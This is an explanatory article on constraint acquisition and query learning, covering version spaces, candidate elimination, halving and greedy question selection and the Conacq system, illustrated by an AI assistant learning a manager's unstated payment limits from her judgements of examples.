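# Learning unstated constraints by asking overseers to judge examples

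## The problem: an overseer who recognises violations but cannot state the rule

People who supervise a system often recognise an unacceptable outcome but cannot write down the rule it breaks. One way to recover the rule is to show them examples and ask whether each one is acceptable. This method grew mostly out of query learning and constraint acquisition. Query learning is the part of machine-learning theory that studies what a program can learn by asking questions. Constraint acquisition is part of constraint programming, in which a modeller lists the conditions any solution must meet, such as no teacher being in two rooms at once, and a general-purpose solver searches for a solution. Constraint acquisition is the attempt to get that list from someone who cannot write it. In *Constraint Acquisition*, Bessiere, Koriche and colleagues (2017) have in mind someone like a school timetabler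 who has solved the problem by hand several times and can tell a workable timetable from an unworkable one, but does not know how to turn that ability into constraints.

For example, an AI assistant may make payments for a firm while a manager oversees it. She can recognise a payment that is too large, but she has never set a limit and would be guessing if asked for one. The possible payments are sorted into 16 levels, from 1 (the smallest) to 16 (the largest). She has already approved level 1. She probably stops approving at some higher level, and the assistant needs to find out which.

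### Rules, cases and answers

The manager is the *overseer*, who judges whether cases are acceptable but is not asked to state the rule. A program can also fill this role. Bessiere and colleagues mention a robot simulator that accepts a sequence of movements if the simulated robot succeeds and rejects it otherwise. A simulator can answer any number of questions, but a person loses patience, so most of the research tries to keep the dialogue short.

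The *target constraint* is the rule that the overseer's correct judgements follow. Suppose it is "acceptable up to level 9", though at the start she cannot state it and the learner (the program that asks her questions) has not identified it. The *bias* is the set of all constraints that the learner treats as possible. The learner's designer fixes this set before the first question. For the payments, the bias holds sixteen constraints of the form "acceptable up to level k and unacceptable above it", one for each k from 1 to 16. The constraint for k = 16 forbids nothing.

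A *candidate* is one rule, or one set of constraints from the bias, that might be the target. Sets are unnecessary in the payment example, because "up to level 9" together with "up to level 12" means "up to level 9". They matter once a rule can also depend on the payee or the hour. The *version space* is the set of candidates that agree with every answer given so far. Her approval of level 1 fits all sixteen limits, so the version space starts with sixteen members.

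In a *membership query*, the learner shows the overseer one complete case and asks whether it is acceptable. The learner asks about a payment at level 6, and she accepts it. This rules out limits 1 to 5, which would have forbidden the payment, and leaves eleven candidates. The learner then asks about level 12, and she refuses it. This rules out limits 12 to 16, which would have allowed it, and leaves the six limits from 6 to 11.

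All six surviving limits allow level 3 and forbid level 14, so asking the overseer about either level would teach the learner nothing if she answers correctly. An *informative query* is one whose answer the version space does not already determine, and only levels 7 to 11 now qualify. Bessiere and colleagues give a general test: a query is informative if at least one candidate survives when the case is added to the record as acceptable, and at least one survives when it is added as unacceptable instead. Level 8 passes, since one answer would leave limits 8 to 11 and the other would leave 6 and 7. Level 3 fails because no surviving limit forbids it.

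*Convergence* is the point at which all remaining candidates accept exactly the same cases. If she accepts level 9 and refuses level 10, only the limit of 9 is left and the dialogue can stop. "Up to level 9" and "up to level 9 and also up to level 12" are different sets of constraints but accept the same payments, so a learner that waited until only one set remained might never stop.

*Collapse* is the opposite failure, in which no candidate agrees with all the answers. It would happen if she accepted level 6 and refused level 4, since no limit does both. A learner that asks only informative queries can never reach collapse, because by definition such a query leaves at least one candidate whichever answer she gives. Once she had accepted level 6, this learner would never ask her about level 4. Reaching convergence is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong in the dialogue. Collapse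 can appear when the examples come from elsewhere, such as old records or cases she volunteers, or when the learner deliberately asks about cases that are already settled.

### Candidate elimination

The procedure just described is *candidate elimination*. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) presented it as a way to find every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative examples without backtracking, and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Mitchell's 1982 journal article is the better-known account. The procedure starts with every rule in the bias, takes the examples one at a time, and discards the rules that disagree with each example. The order of the examples does not affect which rules remain.

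Listing every survivor is easy with sixteen limits and hopeless with millions of candidates. Mitchell's method therefore keeps only the two edges of the version space. One edge holds the strictest surviving candidates, those that allow as little as the answers permit (the literature calls this the specific boundary). The other holds the loosest, which allow as much as the answers permit (the general boundary). Anything in the bias that lies between the two edges is also a survivor. An acceptance can only push the strict edge outwards, and a refusal can only pull the loose edge inwards:

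| Case shown | Answer | Strictest surviving limit | Loosest surviving limit | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | acceptable | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Level 6 | acceptable | 6 | 16 | 11 |
| Level 12 | unacceptable | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Level 9 | acceptable | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Level 10 | unacceptable | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Asking about a level is informative only if it is above the strictest surviving limit and no higher than the loosest. These two limits also determine what the assistant may do before the dialogue ends. After the second question, whichever surviving limit is the true one, the assistant can pay anything up to level 6 and must not pay anything at level 12 or above, so only levels 7 to 11 are undecided.

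Payment limits are unusually simple because they can be ordered in a single line from strict to loose. In *Constraint Acquisition as Semi-Automatic Modeling*, Coletta, Bessiere and colleagues (2003) work through a case where the candidates cannot all be ordered this way. The unknown constraint is a relation between two numbers, and the bias contains six candidates: less than, at most, equal, at least, greater than, and different. At the start, the strict edge is "no pair is acceptable" and the loose edge is "every pair is acceptable". The overseer accepts (1, 1), so the strict edge moves out to "equal". She refuses (2, 1), so the loose edge moves in to "at most", which excludes that pair but still allows equal numbers. She then refuses (0, 3), which "at most" allows, so the loose edge moves in to "equal" and meets the strict edge.

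A refusal can also have several possible explanations. Suppose the payment rules could mention the hour as well as the amount, and the overseer refuses a level 12 payment at midnight. The payment may have been too large or too late, and the learner has to keep both explanations until another case separates them. An acceptance doesn't have this ambiguity, because it shows that both the amount and the hour are allowed. This asymmetry causes much of the difficulty of learning several constraints at once.

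### Why the learner does not simply propose a rule

It would seem quicker to show the overseer a complete rule and ask whether it is right. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), which set out the standard list of question types, calls this an *equivalence query*. The answer is either yes or a counterexample, meaning a case that the rule classifies wrongly. Angluin uses poker to show how equivalence queries differ from membership queries. In a membership query, the learner presents two particular hands and asks whether the first beats the second. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a description, such as "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value", and the answer is no, with a pair of hands for which the description fails.

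Equivalence queries can find a target with far fewer questions than membership queries. Take a machine with ten on/off switches, of which only one combination is acceptable. Each refusal rules out only the combination tested, so by an argument of Angluin's the learner may need as many as 1,023 membership queries (2 to the power of 10, less one). A single equivalence query proposing that no combination is acceptable would reveal the right one, because it is the only possible counterexample. Bessiere and colleagues state the contrast as two theorems. If the target lies in the bias, the learner can always find it with a number of equivalence queries that grows no faster than the number of constraints in the bias. For some biases, the number of membership queries needed grows faster than that.

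The switches example also shows that equivalence queries are powerful because the overseer has done the searching. Bessiere and colleagues call these queries "unreasonable" in this setting, chiefly because the user cannot articulate the constraints to begin with. In the payments example, to correctly answer yes to "acceptable up to level 9", the manager has to be sure that level 9 is fine and level 10 is not, which is all there is to know about the limit. An overseer who could reliably answer such questions could run through the sixteen limits in her head, stop at the first yes, and state the rule herself. With a large bias she could not get through the list, so being able to answer these questions is close to being able to state the rule, but not quite the same.

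This argument is a deduction from an assumption about users, and Bessiere and colleagues present it as such, without observations of people. Real people can often criticise a draft they could not have written. If told that the assistant will pay anything up to level 14, the manager may object at once that level 13 is far too much. Her objection contains a judged case, which the learner can treat like any other refusal. Her approval is less reliable, since it may mean only that she didn't think of a counterexample. The argument is therefore a good reason not to let a dialogue end on her approval of a stated rule, but a much weaker reason never to show her one.

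Angluin warned that it may be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer equivalence queries, which ask whether a proposed rule is exactly right, correctly. Angluin suggested instead drawing cases at random, having the expert classify them, and accepting the rule if it gets them all right. A rule that is wrong on at least a fraction e of cases passes q independent draws with probability at most (1 − e) to the power q, so a rule that errs on a tenth of cases or more has less than a 1% chance of passing 44 draws. The guarantee applies only to cases as they ordinarily arise. If level 10 payments are rare, a rule that wrongly allows them will probably pass, however costly each one is.

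Membership queries are not always the natural questions to ask. Angluin gives the example of X-rays of possible tumours. A program would have to fabricate a realistic image showing only the features in question, and a more general question might suit the expert better. Payments and timetables are easy to make up, so this is less of a problem for them.

### From "no, because" to plain "no"

The first systems of this kind in constraint programming let users explain why they rejected a suggestion. *Suggestion strategies for constraint-based Matchmaker agents* (Freuder and Wallace, 1998) describes a program that proposes solutions to a customer and learns about the customer's problem from the reaction. *Explaining Ourselves* (Freuder, 2017) recalls the user's part of the conversation as "no, because". The user rejects a suggestion and states the constraint it violates, and the program adds that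 constraint before suggesting something else. In simple simulations, Freuder and Wallace found a trade-off between choosing suggestions that reach an acceptable solution sooner and choosing ones that draw more information from the customer.

The matchmaker's customer cannot list every constraint in advance but can name one when something breaks it. In *Query Generation for Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2002), O'Connell, O'Sullivan and Freuder studied users who cannot name it even then. These users recognise when a case satisfies or violates a constraint but "cannot articulate the constraint itself". The researchers compared several heuristics for choosing questions that keep the dialogue short, and found that the best choice depends on how the candidates are arranged and how helpful the user is. They also wrote a companion workshop paper that year, *Strategies for interactive constraint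 acquisition* (Freuder, O'Connell and O'Sullivan, 2002). Both the problem and the method in the payment example are essentially theirs. They dealt with one unknown constraint at a time; a year later Coletta and colleagues, including all three, extended the approach to whole networks of constraints.

An overseer who cannot state the rule can sometimes still give part of the reason for a rejection. Coletta and colleagues point out that a customer who turns down a flat may well add that the living room is too small, so the learner knows that the room's size matters but not what the minimum is.

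### What has to hold

Candidate elimination finds the target only if three things are true, and the later evidence bears on each of them.

The target has to lie in the bias. Suppose the manager's real rule is "up to level 9, and also level 13, because that is the rent". The learner happens to ask about level 13, which she correctly accepts, and then about levels 15 and 14, which she correctly refuses. The version space converges on a limit of 13 without collapsing, and the assistant will now make payments at levels 10, 11 and 12, which she would have refused. Coletta and colleagues measured how often a faulty bias makes the version space collapse, using a simulated teacher who supplied 1,000 examples from random targets of 50 constraints, with 100 targets at each setting. When a tenth of the target's constraints were outside the bias, the version space collapsed for 47% of the targets. At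 a quarter it collapsed for 78%, and at a half for all of them. Some of the cases without a collapse were harmless, because the other constraints in the target can force a missing one into a form that the bias does contain. Still, a slightly wrong bias went undetected about half the time, even with examples supplied by a teacher. A learner that chooses its own questions avoids the settled cases where a contradiction could appear.

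Her answers also have to be correct, because elimination is permanent. If she accepts level 12 by mistake, the method discards the limit of 9, and no later answer can restore it. The method cannot treat a candidate as unlikely but still possible. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* notes that candidate elimination adds no preference among rules beyond the choice of what to include at the start, and that its version space easily becomes empty.

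Finally, the target must not change during the dialogue. Freuder observes that people's needs and preferences may shift, so keeping track of them is a task in itself. Suppose the manager accepts level 8 on Monday, but a cash shortage lowers her limit to 5 by Friday. Her judgements on both days are correct when she makes them, but the learner discarded the limit of 5 on Monday and cannot return to it.

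## Choosing the next question when one constraint is unknown

From here on, we assume that the manager's limit is in the bias and stays fixed, and that she answers correctly. The number of questions the learner needs then depends on which payments it asks about. With sixteen possible limits, one way of choosing payments can take fifteen questions, while another never takes more than four.

### Halving

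A *halving query* is a membership query that removes about half of the version space whichever answer comes. A learner that uses such queries works like this:

1. If all surviving candidates accept the same cases, stop.
2. For each case it could show, count the surviving candidates that accept it.
3. Show the overseer the case whose count is closest to half the number of survivors.
4. Discard the candidates that disagree with her answer and return to step 1.

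The learner first asks about a payment at level 9, because limits 9 to 16, half of the sixteen, allow it. If the manager's limit is 9, she accepts, and eight limits remain. She then refuses levels 13, 11 and 10 in turn, which leaves only 9. Any other limit also takes four questions, because each answer rules out exactly half of the remaining limits.

No strategy can guarantee finding the rule among sixteen candidates in fewer than four questions. The learner's next question can depend only on the answers so far, and q yes-or-no answers can form at most 2 to the power of q sequences. Each sequence leads the learner to one rule, so distinguishing N candidates that accept different cases takes at least N sequences. Therefore 2 to the power of q must be at least N, and q must be at least log2 N. That means at least 4 questions for sixteen candidates and at least 5 for twenty, since log2 20 is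 about 4.3.

The same limit applies to averages. If all N candidates are equally likely, no strategy can average fewer than log2 N yes-or-no questions. Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019) note in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* that with K possible answers to each question, the bound becomes log_K N. An overseer who gives a reason with each "no" can therefore reduce the number of questions needed. For example, one who could answer "fine", "too large", "too late" or "both" might separate sixteen candidates in two questions, while yes-or-no answers would take at least four on average.

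Reaching the bound requires that, before each question, some case splits the remaining candidates about evenly. The payment limits always provide such a case because they form a chain. The number of limits that allow a level falls by one at each step, from sixteen at level 1 to one at level 16, so exactly eight allow level 9.

### When no case splits the candidates evenly

Other sets of candidates may have no case that exactly half of them accept. Step 3 still works, because some case always comes closest to half. The procedure is then called *greedy splitting*, or generalised binary search. It is greedy because it takes the largest immediate gain, regardless of how the answer affects later questions. Finding the best possible sequence of questions is NP-hard, so no known method does it in reasonable time for large sets. Greedy splitting is faster to compute but may need more questions than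 the best sequence.

Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, proved a limit on how many questions greedy splitting needs compared with the best possible strategy. Each candidate has a weight, the probability that it is the target, and the learner always picks the question that splits the total weight most evenly. If the best possible strategy needs Q questions on average, greedy splitting needs at most 4Q ln(1/w) on average, where w is the smallest weight. For N equally weighted candidates, the bound is 4Q ln N.

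The guarantee is useless for sixteen candidates. It allows greedy splitting to take eleven times the best average, or 44 questions if the best is 4, even though fifteen are always enough. It becomes useful for large sets. If a million equally likely candidates can be separated in 20 questions on average, greedy splitting needs an average of at most about 1,100. That is well above the best average but far fewer than a search through the whole list would take.

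The proof starts from the fact that a short best strategy must contain at least one good question. If the best strategy averages Q questions, some question removes on average a share of the weight on the order of 1/Q, and the greedy rule finds one at least as good. The proof also requires that asking a question later never removes more weight on average. For example, asking about level 9 removes eight candidates at the start, but only three once limits 6 to 11 are all that remain. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, stated this kind of diminishing return as a general condition and showed that a greedy rule is close to the best possible wherever the condition holds, including in medical diagnosis and learning from queries.

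Greedy splitting can still do noticeably worse than the best strategy. Dasgupta describes candidates that fall into several dense clusters, each easy to search once the learner has found the right one. The best strategy starts with questions that identify the cluster, but the greedy rule skips them because they remove few candidates. Very unequal weights widen the gap. In one of Dasgupta's constructions, with 201 candidates, the best strategy needs fewer than three questions on average, while greedy splitting needs at least fifty.

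For equal weights, Li and colleagues tightened the guarantee to about 6 log N / log Q times the best average. In the example with a million candidates, this lowers the factor from about 55 to about 28. If the best strategy averages a thousand questions, the factor is 12. They also proved that no analysis of the greedy rule can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

In *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, Szyfelbein (2026) has the learner greedily pick a group of questions that together cut the candidates into much smaller pieces, instead of judging questions one at a time. This strategy stays within 3.65 log2 N times the best achievable worst case and 7.3 log2 N times the best achievable average. The average-case bound is looser than Dasgupta's 4 ln N (about 2.8 log2 N), but the proof is much simpler, covers both measures at once,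 and allows questions to differ in cost.

These guarantees all compare greedy splitting with the best strategy for the same candidates, so if the best strategy needs many questions, greedy splitting will too. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives two conditions that together guarantee greedy splitting finishes within a constant factor of log2 N questions.

Nowak's first condition is that there is some way of drawing cases at random for which every candidate accepts about as often as it refuses. For any way of drawing cases, we can measure the gap between these two frequencies for each candidate and take the largest. Let c be the smallest value this largest gap can have across all ways of drawing cases. It is 0 for perfect balance and 1 if some candidate accepts everything or refuses everything. The second condition is that one can get from any case to any other in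 steps that each change the verdict of at most k candidates. Nowak calls a set of cases with this property k-neighborly.

Together, the two conditions serve the same purpose for other sets as single steps did for the chain. Balance means that either some case splits the remaining candidates fairly evenly, or most of them accept one case and most refuse another. Along a path from the accepted case to the refused one, the majority must switch from accepting to refusing. If each step changes few verdicts, some case on the path must split the candidates almost evenly, unless only a handful are left. Nowak's theorem limits the number of questions to log N / log(1/λ), rounded up, where λ is the larger of (1 + c)/2 and (k + 1)/(k + 2).

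For the payment limits, k is 1. The limit of 16 allows every payment in the example, so c is 1 and the theorem gives no bound. Adding a payment that every candidate limit forbids, such as one that empties the account, fixes this. The learner never has to ask about that payment, so the dialogue doesn't change. Drawing it half the time and level 1 the other half reduces c to 0. Then λ is 2/3 and the theorem gives an upper bound of 7 questions, though the learner needs only 4.

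The theorem is more useful for sets where the answer is less obvious. Suppose the rule permits amounts in a band, "at least a and less than b", and every candidate band covers at least a tenth of the range. Then c is at most 0.8, and greedy splitting needs at most about 6.6 log2 N questions, however many bands there are.

### Loosening the strictest candidate

With halving, the learner first asks about level 9 when it knows only that level 1 is fine. A more cautious learner can ask about the smallest step beyond what the overseer has already accepted. This is a *least-generalisation query*, a membership query on a case just outside the strictest surviving candidate.

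The idea depends on an ordering of the candidates. *Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2001), an early position paper, treats acquisition as a search through constraints whose order from specific to general is known. The learner uses that order to choose a case whose acceptance would push the strict edge of the version space outwards as little as possible:

1. Take a strictest surviving candidate.
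2. Find the cases that it refuses but at least one other survivor accepts. If there are none, stop.
3. Show the overseer the one whose acceptance would force the smallest loosening.
4. Discard the candidates that disagree with her answer and return to step 1.

For the payment limits, this means asking about each level in increasing order. If the limit is 9, the manager accepts levels 2 to 9 and then refuses level 10.

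The refusal at level 10 resembles what Patrick Winston called a *near miss*. Around 1970, at MIT, Winston wrote a program that learned descriptions of structures made of toy blocks. A teacher showed it an arch, then a structure that failed to be an arch for one reason, such as its uprights touching. Because this was the only important difference, the program could conclude that an arch needs a gap between its uprights. A refused least-generalisation query is informative for the same reason. The manager's refusal of a level 12 payment at midnight had two possible explanations, but when a refused payment differs from an accepted one only in its hour, the hour must be the reason for the refusal.

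Winston's teacher knew what an arch was and chose near misses to teach specific points about it. The manager cannot do this reliably because she does not know where her limit is. The learner has to construct the case itself, and it finds out whether the case is a near miss or another acceptable payment only when she answers.

### Three shapes of candidate set

How the two strategies compare depends on how the candidates are arranged. On the chain of sixteen limits, halving always takes four questions. Climbing takes k questions for a limit of k, except that a limit of 16 takes only 15. If all limits are equally likely, climbing takes 135/16 questions on average, or about 8.4. But climbing shows the manager at most one unacceptable payment, just one level above her limit. Halving shows her two on average, and they can be far over the limit. If her limit is 1, she sees payments at levels 9,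 5, 3 and 2, and refuses them all.

Now suppose the manager's rule is about the properties of a payment. She has accepted one that went to an approved supplier, had an invoice, was in the home currency, fell within office hours and used an account the firm had paid before. Her rule could require any subset of these five properties, including all or none, so there are 32 candidates. Sixteen of them accept a payment that lacks only the invoice, so asking about that payment is a halving query. It is also a least-generalisation query, because the strictest candidate requires all five properties and the smallest loosening drops one. The two strategies therefore lead to the same five questions, which is exactly the log2 bound.

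The number relations in the example from Coletta and colleagues are a small instance of this structure. Once the overseer has accepted (1, 1), four relations remain possible: "equal", "at most", "at least" and "any pair". Under either strategy, asking about (1, 2) and (2, 1) distinguishes them.

A learner can also test several properties at once. Bessiere, Coletta and colleagues call such a query "optimistic" in *Query-driven Constraint Acquisition*, because it teaches a lot if the overseer accepts and little if she refuses. Suppose the payment lacks three of the five properties. Acceptance leaves 4 of the 32 candidates, and refusal leaves 28. If all candidates are equally likely, the question removes 7 on average, compared with 16 for a payment that lacks one property. Asking it makes sense only if the learner has reason to think the overseer requires very little. In the extreme case, she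 accepts a payment that lacks all five properties, and one question settles what she requires.

This set is easier than Nowak's conditions suggest. Every step away from the known payment removes at least one property and so changes the verdict of at least 16 candidates. Even if we add a payment that is always refused, which brings c down to 0, k is 16 and the theorem's upper bound is 61 questions, although five are enough. The conditions guarantee a short dialogue when they hold, but a dialogue can also be short when they don't.

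In the remaining shape, the candidates have nothing in common. Suppose the assistant may order from sixteen unrelated suppliers, and the manager objects to exactly one of them. There are again sixteen candidates and the log2 bound is again 4, but no strategy comes close to it because, as with the ten switches, an answer may remove only one candidate. In the worst case she accepts orders from fifteen suppliers in a row, and the average is again about 8.4. Greedy splitting doesn't help, since every supplier splits the candidates equally badly. Least generalisation doesn't help either, since no candidate is stricter than any other, so the learner takes them one at a time.

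| Candidates | Halving or greedy splitting | Least generalisation | Unacceptable cases shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 payment limits in a chain | 4 questions | 1 to 15, average 8.4 | halving: 0 to 4, average 2; least generalisation: at most 1 |
| 32 combinations of five required properties | 5 questions | 5 questions | 0 to 5, average 2.5, for both |
| 16 unrelated suppliers, one forbidden | 1 to 15, average 8.4 | 1 to 15, average 8.4 | at most 1, for both |

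Nowak describes the same difficulty with intervals that do not overlap, where no method does better than trying them one by one. Nowak also suggests changing what the learner may ask. In the supplier example, the learner could show a plan that orders from eight suppliers. The manager would refuse the plan if it included the forbidden supplier and accept it otherwise, so four such plans would identify that supplier. This works only if the manager would notice one forbidden supplier in a list of eight.

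Rules with rare exceptions are hard to learn on average, not only in the worst case. Dasgupta considers rules that mark exactly d out of m cases as positive, where d is at least 2 and at most half of m. Every strategy then needs at least m/8 questions on average. In Dasgupta's other example, the cases are m points on a circle, and a straight line separates the acceptable ones from the rest. Some of these rules single out one point, and finding them can take a question about every point. But most put long stretches of the circle on both sides of the line, so the average number of questions over all rules grows only with log m. The number of questions needed therefore depends on whether the overseer's exceptions come in blocks or singly.

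These examples help explain why the best strategy in *Query Generation for Interactive Constraint Acquisition* depended on both how the candidates were arranged and how helpful the user was. The table shows the effect of the arrangement, with halving taking less than half as many questions as climbing on the chain, but the strategies tying on the other two sets.

Even on the chain, climbing can need fewer questions than halving if the manager helps, for example by opening with a payment close to the largest she would approve. If her limit is 9 and she opens with level 8, climbing needs two questions, levels 9 and 10. Halving must search the limits from 8 to 16, which takes at least three questions, for example levels 12, 10 and 9. If she opens with level 1 instead, climbing needs nine questions and halving needs four.

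A learner that believes the limit is probably close to something the overseer has already approved can express this by giving the strictest limit weight 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. The case that splits the total weight evenly is then always the one just above the strictest remaining limit, so greedy splitting asks the same questions as climbing, and both average about two. If the belief is wrong, the learner may still need fifteen questions.

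### What a count of questions leaves out

Counting questions treats them all as equally hard to answer. Any strategy that settles on a limit of 9 must ask about levels 9 and 10, because only the answer about level 9 can rule out a limit of 8, and only the answer about level 10 can rule out a limit of 10. These two questions are likely to be the hardest for the manager, since people have trouble with borderline cases. Climbing also asks seven questions about levels 2 to 8, most of them easy, while halving also asks about levels 13 and 11. The two strategies probably differ less in effort than in number of questions, which is nine for climbing and four for halving.

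Unfamiliar cases can be hard to judge even when they are far from any border. Dasgupta warns that artificially constructed queries can be unnatural and "bewildering for a human to classify", and prefers to choose from a pool of real cases that nobody has judged yet. When the rule has a single threshold, a learner choosing from a pool still needs few questions. With 1,000 past payments of different sizes, it can ask about ten and infer the manager's verdict on the rest. But the pool may lack the cases the learner needs. If past payments were all at levels 1 to 3 or 14 to 16, the learner could not use them to tell apart any of the possible limits from 3 to 13.

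When some questions take more effort than others, the learner can pick the one expected to eliminate the most candidates per unit of effort. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (2025) shows that the average total effort under this rule is at most 8(1 + ln N) times the lowest possible. Suppose the manager needs ten minutes to judge a level 9 payment and two minutes to judge a level 13 payment. At the start, asking about level 9 eliminates eight candidates on average, or 0.8 per minute. Asking about level 13 eliminates six, or 3 per minute, so the learner asks about level 13 first.

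To use this rule, the assistant must know how much burden a question will impose before asking it. That is a problem when the overseer can judge a case only after the assistant has carried it out, because the damage then depends on her answer. An acceptable payment does no harm, but an unacceptable one may be hard to recover. On the chain, halving leads to two unacceptable payments on average and climbing to 0.94. If each does as much damage as H extra questions, the total burden is equivalent to 4 + 2H questions for halving and about 8.4 + 0.94H for climbing, so climbing is better once H exceeds about 4.2. This comparison understates the damage from halving relative to climbing, because it counts a payment eight levels over the limit as no worse than one a single level over.

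The usual remedy is to ask about a hypothetical case. The assistant describes a level 9 payment and asks whether the manager would approve it, without moving any money. A refusal is then no worse than an acceptance, so halving is again the better strategy. This method relies on her judging the description as she would judge the real case. That is a reasonable assumption for a payment if only the amount matters. It is less safe for a letter to an important customer, because a summary could leave out a phrase she would have objected to. The assistant can instead show her the complete draft before sending it.

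Sometimes even a full draft is not enough. The manager may not be able to tell whether a payment reminder is too harsh until customers respond. The assistant then has to send reminders to find out, and it does the least damage by making each one only slightly firmer than the last one she found acceptable.

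## Learning several constraints at once: algorithms and limits

The payment limit was a single unknown constraint. Most overseers have several rules in mind, and a refusal doesn't show which of them the case broke.

Suppose the assistant also schedules four monthly payments, each in one of weeks 1 to 4. The manager has an unstated rule that payroll (payment 1) and rent (payment 4) must not leave the account in the same week. The learner doesn't know which payments her rules concern or how many rules she has. For each pair of payments, its bias contains three constraints: the first goes out no later than the second (≤), no earlier than the second (≥), or in a different week (≠). Four payments make six pairs, so the bias contains 18 constraints. Any subset of them might be the target network, so there are 2^18 (262,144) candidates.

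### Conacq's record of the version space

Conacq, a system that Bessiere and colleagues built, doesn't list the candidates. It keeps a logical record with one entry for each constraint in the bias, which is either in the target network or not. After each answer, Conacq works out which constraints the case violates and updates the record:

- If the case is acceptable, none of those constraints can be in the target, so Conacq strikes them all out.
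- If the case is unacceptable, at least one of them must be in the target, so Conacq adds the condition "at least one of these".

A set of constraints remains a candidate if it contains no constraint that Conacq has ruled out and meets every "at least one of these" condition. The record's size is at most the number of answers times the number of constraints in the bias, however many candidates remain.

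Mitchell's method of storing the two edges of the version space can become impractical here, because the loose edge can grow enormous. The strict edge is still simple, since it has only one survivor, the set of all constraints not yet struck out. But if ten refusals each have two possible explanations, and no two refusals share an explanation, there can be 1,024 (2^10) loosest survivors. Conacq stores the same information as ten short conditions.

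Bessiere and colleagues work through the scheduling example with four abstract variables, x1 to x4, and the target x1 ≠ x4. The first three cases come from the overseer, and the learner chooses the other five:

| Weeks of payments 1, 2, 3, 4 | Answer | Undecided constraints it violates | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | acceptable | all six ≥ | 4,096 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | acceptable | all six ≤ | 64 |
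| 1, 1, 1, 1 | unacceptable | all six ≠ | 63 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | acceptable | x1 ≠ x2 | 31 |
| 2, 1, 1, 3 | acceptable | x2 ≠ x3 | 15 |
| 2, 3, 1, 1 | acceptable | x3 ≠ x4 | 7 |
| 1, 3, 1, 2 | acceptable | x1 ≠ x3 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3, 1 | acceptable | x2 ≠ x4 | 1 |

The first two acceptances show that she doesn't require any payment to go out before or after another. That leaves the six ≠ constraints, which form 64 possible sets. Her refusal of "everything in week 1" rules out only the empty set. Each of the next five schedules puts one pair of payments in the same week, and her acceptance rules out the constraint on that pair. This leaves only x1 ≠ x4, which the learner never tested on its own. It concludes that x1 ≠ x4 is in the target because no other remaining constraint can explain the refusal in the third row, so the result depends on that one answer.

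The learner can also use the record to choose informative questions. It takes the constraints that a case violates and removes those already struck out. If none remain, the manager is certain to accept the case. If the remaining constraints include every one in some "at least one of these" condition, she is certain to refuse it. Her answer to any other case is informative. After the first three rows, for example, asking about the schedule 1, 3, 2, 4 would teach the learner nothing because it violates only constraints that Conacq has struck out. Asking about 2, 2, 2, 2 would also teach it nothing because that schedule violates all six ≠ constraints.

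### One undecided constraint or many

Each of the five chosen questions violates exactly one undecided constraint, so it is a halving query. The first leaves 31 candidates if the manager accepts and 32 if she refuses. This strategy identifies the target among the 63 candidates in five or six questions, whatever the target is. No strategy can guarantee fewer than six, because log2 63 is just under 6.

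The optimistic queries described earlier violate many undecided constraints at once. The schedule 1, 1, 1, 3 puts the first three payments in the same week, violating three of the six ≠ constraints. If the manager accepts it, only 7 of the 63 candidates remain, compared with 56 if she refuses. Under her actual rule, she accepts 1, 1, 1, 3 and then 2, 1, 1, 1, so the learner identifies the rule after two questions instead of five. But if the learner opens with 1, 1, 3, 1, which Bessiere and colleagues give as an equally optimistic choice, she refuses because payroll and rent fall in the same week, and the learner eliminates only 7 candidates.

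If all 63 candidates are equally likely, the chance that she accepts 1, 1, 1, 3 is only one in nine, so the learner does better testing one constraint at a time. But when the bias contains every relation on every pair, it is often reasonable to expect the target to have few constraints, which favours optimistic queries.

Conacq builds either kind of question by writing a second constraint problem and passing it to a solver. Each solution to this problem is a case that violates the desired number of undecided constraints. If the solver finds no such case, Conacq allows the number to be one higher or lower and tries again.

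### When constraints depend on each other

Sometimes no case violates exactly one undecided constraint. Suppose the manager wants three payments to go out in the same week, so that x1 = x2 = x3, and she has accepted the schedule 2, 2, 2. This rules out the three ≠ constraints and leaves six undecided, a ≤ and a ≥ for each pair. Bessiere and colleagues point out that every further schedule violates zero, two or three of these. If all three weeks are equal, it violates none. If only two are equal, as in 2, 2, 3, the third payment differs from both of the others, so the schedule violates two. If all three differ, each pair violates one, for a total of three.

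The six undecided constraints form 64 sets. A question that splits the sets as evenly as possible, such as the schedule 2, 2, 3, leaves 16 after an acceptance and 48 after a refusal. The imbalance is somewhat smaller than these counts suggest, because many of the sets have the same meaning. For example, x1 ≤ x2 and x2 ≤ x3 together imply x1 ≤ x3, so adding the third constraint changes nothing. The 64 sets amount to 29 different rules, which the schedule 2, 2, 3 splits fairly evenly, into 12 and 17. Conacq cannot take this into account because it works with the number of sets.

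Dependence also makes it hard to tell when to stop. In the same example, six refusals are enough to establish that all three payments must share a week: (2, 2, 3), (4, 4, 1), (1, 2, 2), (3, 1, 1), (2, 4, 2) and (2, 1, 2). Each refusal has two possible explanations, so the learner has to combine refusals to work out what is required. The refusal of (2, 2, 3) means that the target contains x1 ≥ x3 or x2 ≥ x3, and the refusal of (1, 2, 2) means that it contains x1 ≥ x2 or x1 ≥ x3. If x1 ≥ x3 is not in the target, then both x1 ≥ x2 and x2 ≥ x3 are, and together they imply it. Either way, payment 1 cannot go out before payment 3. Similar reasoning settles the other five constraints. After all six refusals, 18 different sets of constraints are still possible, but they all have the same meaning.

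### What is easy and what is hard

Checking for collapse is easy even in a large problem. The learner takes the strictest remaining candidate, which contains every constraint not yet ruled out, and tests it on each refused case. If it accepts one of them, every looser candidate does too, so the version space is empty. The work is proportional to the number of cases times the number of constraints in the bias, so Bessiere and colleagues class this check as polynomial.

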